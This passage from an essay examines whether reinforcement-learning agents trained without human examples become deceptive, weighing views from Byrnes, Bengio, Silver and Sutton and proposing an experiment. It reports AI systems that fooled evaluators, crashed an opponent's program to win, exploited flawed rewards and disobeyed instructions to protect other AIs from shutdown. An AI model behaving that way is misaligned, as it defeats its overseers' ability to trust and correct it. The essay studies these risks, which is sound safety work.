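The best reply is that the claw and the digital organisms misled their judges in tasks with no opponent. They scored higher when the judge made a mistake, and an overseer who can see only part of a system's work may unintentionally create the same incentive. Some kinds of training don't create it. For example, a program rewarded only when a reliable proof checker accepts its answer gains nothing by making a bad proof look convincing.

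Critics can also object that game-playing programs have no general aims. Byrnes agrees that such programs are harmless, but argues in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (artificial general intelligence) that this is because they are confined, not because they have good motives. He gives the example of an evolved program that played a version of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. It won by default by requesting moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. Its programmers could fix this, but Byrnes expects a capable agent in the real world to foresee such interference and prevent it, for example by convincing people that it is on their side.

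This argument about general agents is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on bluffing carrying over from games. An agent that can predict what its overseers will do might work out for itself that misleading them would benefit it, even if it had never played poker. Game results support the argument by showing that reward alone can lead to deception, but they don't show that an agent would learn a general habit of deceiving.

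Chen and colleagues cite some evidence that training a language model on a narrow task can make it deceptive in unrelated areas. But the models they cite had already been trained on human text, and may have learned from it that people who behave badly in one area often do so in others. A system trained without human examples might not learn that connection.

The strongest objection may be that no system trained from scratch is known to have gone from bluffing opponents to deceiving its developers. Park and colleagues' survey includes programs that bluffed opponents and others that fooled a test or a human rater, but none that did both. The best reply is that the game programs could only play, so they had no way to deceive anyone outside the game. The absence of such deception is therefore not evidence of either honesty or a general tendency to deceive.

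Researchers could test for such a tendency by training one agent from scratch on many games with hidden information, and another on equally difficult games in which everyone sees everything. Both agents would then start a new task that requires them to report their actions to an overseer. Researchers would have to compare the reports before either agent received any reward for reporting, since both could later learn to mislead if doing so increased their reward. If the first agent's reports were more misleading, it would probably have carried something over from the games.

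Deception may become harder to detect while developers wait for a clear case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that detecting deception without removing the goals behind it may select for systems that hide it better. Ofria's organisms are a simple example of this. If developers kept only the systems that passed their tests, a lack of known cases would become less reassuring over time.

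### What Bengio, Byrnes, Silver and Sutton expect

Bengio faults both imitation and reinforcement learning. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said that models inherit drives such as self-preservation from the people they imitate, and that reinforcement learning gives them an incentive to pursue subgoals nobody asked for and to exploit flaws in the reward. His interviewer said that training AI systems to pursue goals seemed the greater danger, but Bengio replied that he was worried about both.

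His evidence that imitation matters is that AI systems have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as reward-seeking but easy to explain as imitation of people. His explanation is plausible, though a system trained from scratch might also learn to protect others if it shared a reward with them, much as the robot clones learned to help each other.

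Bengio also gave two explanations for self-preservation on a World Economic Forum podcast: models may copy the human wish to survive, and an agent needs to keep running to complete almost any task. Training without human examples would remove the first reason but not the second.

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, still trains on human text. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling most of that text as things that someone said, and keeping a separate form for statements about the world. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the system should look for the best explanation of why they wrote it, which may be that they are mistaken. Users could then ask how likely it is that the Earth is flat, instead of what a person would reply.

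The training never rewards a prediction for its effects on anyone. This resembles the control that made the signaller honest in the war game. To keep it that way, developers must also not choose between versions based on what happens when people use them. If they kept the version whose answers users liked best, its effects on people would again influence which behaviour survived.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. One assumption is that dangerous predictors are rare among all those that training could produce, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. The paper lists what the labelling system must do but does not provide a finished method. Bengio and colleagues call a system "honest" if its probabilities don't depend on what it would gain from an answer, so an honest system can still be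 wrong. The proposal is a serious alternative to removing human data, but it has not yet been shown to work at scale.

Byrnes takes nearly the opposite view and sees imitation as the main reason today's language models are not ruthless. He thinks an AI can achieve impressive things either by imitating people who do them or by searching for actions that achieve a goal. He argues that agents that search this way are ruthless by default, because a rule such as "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

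He doesn't think learning from reward has to end this way. In his view, human brains also choose actions through reinforcement learning and planning, but evolution gave people social instincts that make them care about others. He says nobody knows how to write a reward function that does the same for an AI. This puts him close to the rival claim, since the reward determines whether an agent trained without imitation will be trustworthy.

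Much of the evidence Byrnes cites is of programs that exploit flawed rewards, and many of them, like the tic-tac-toe player, misled nobody. He also expects powerful agents to cooperate while it benefits them, so honest behavior in present experiments would not prove him wrong, and his prediction is hard to test before such agents exist. A commenter on his essay objects that language models, though they now undergo more reinforcement learning, might keep human-like goals because they began by imitating people. Byrnes replies that this influence would fade as the models kept learning for themselves.

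David Silver and Richard Sutton are more confident about agents that learn from experience, and their book chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) proposes a new generation of them. In his response, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that powerful future systems will probably resemble game-playing programs more than language models. But he says Silver and Sutton treat making these future systems obey people, or care about human welfare, as a straightforward problem that they already know how to solve in outline, and he strongly disagrees.

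Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing an unusually pure form of this approach. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the company's investors, Huang and Lin describe an agent with "No pre-training. No imitation." It is meant to learn everything from the consequences of its own actions. Such an agent would have no human examples of excuses or honesty to copy. Whether it misled people would depend heavily on which outcomes were rewarded and whether it could achieve them by making someone believe something false.
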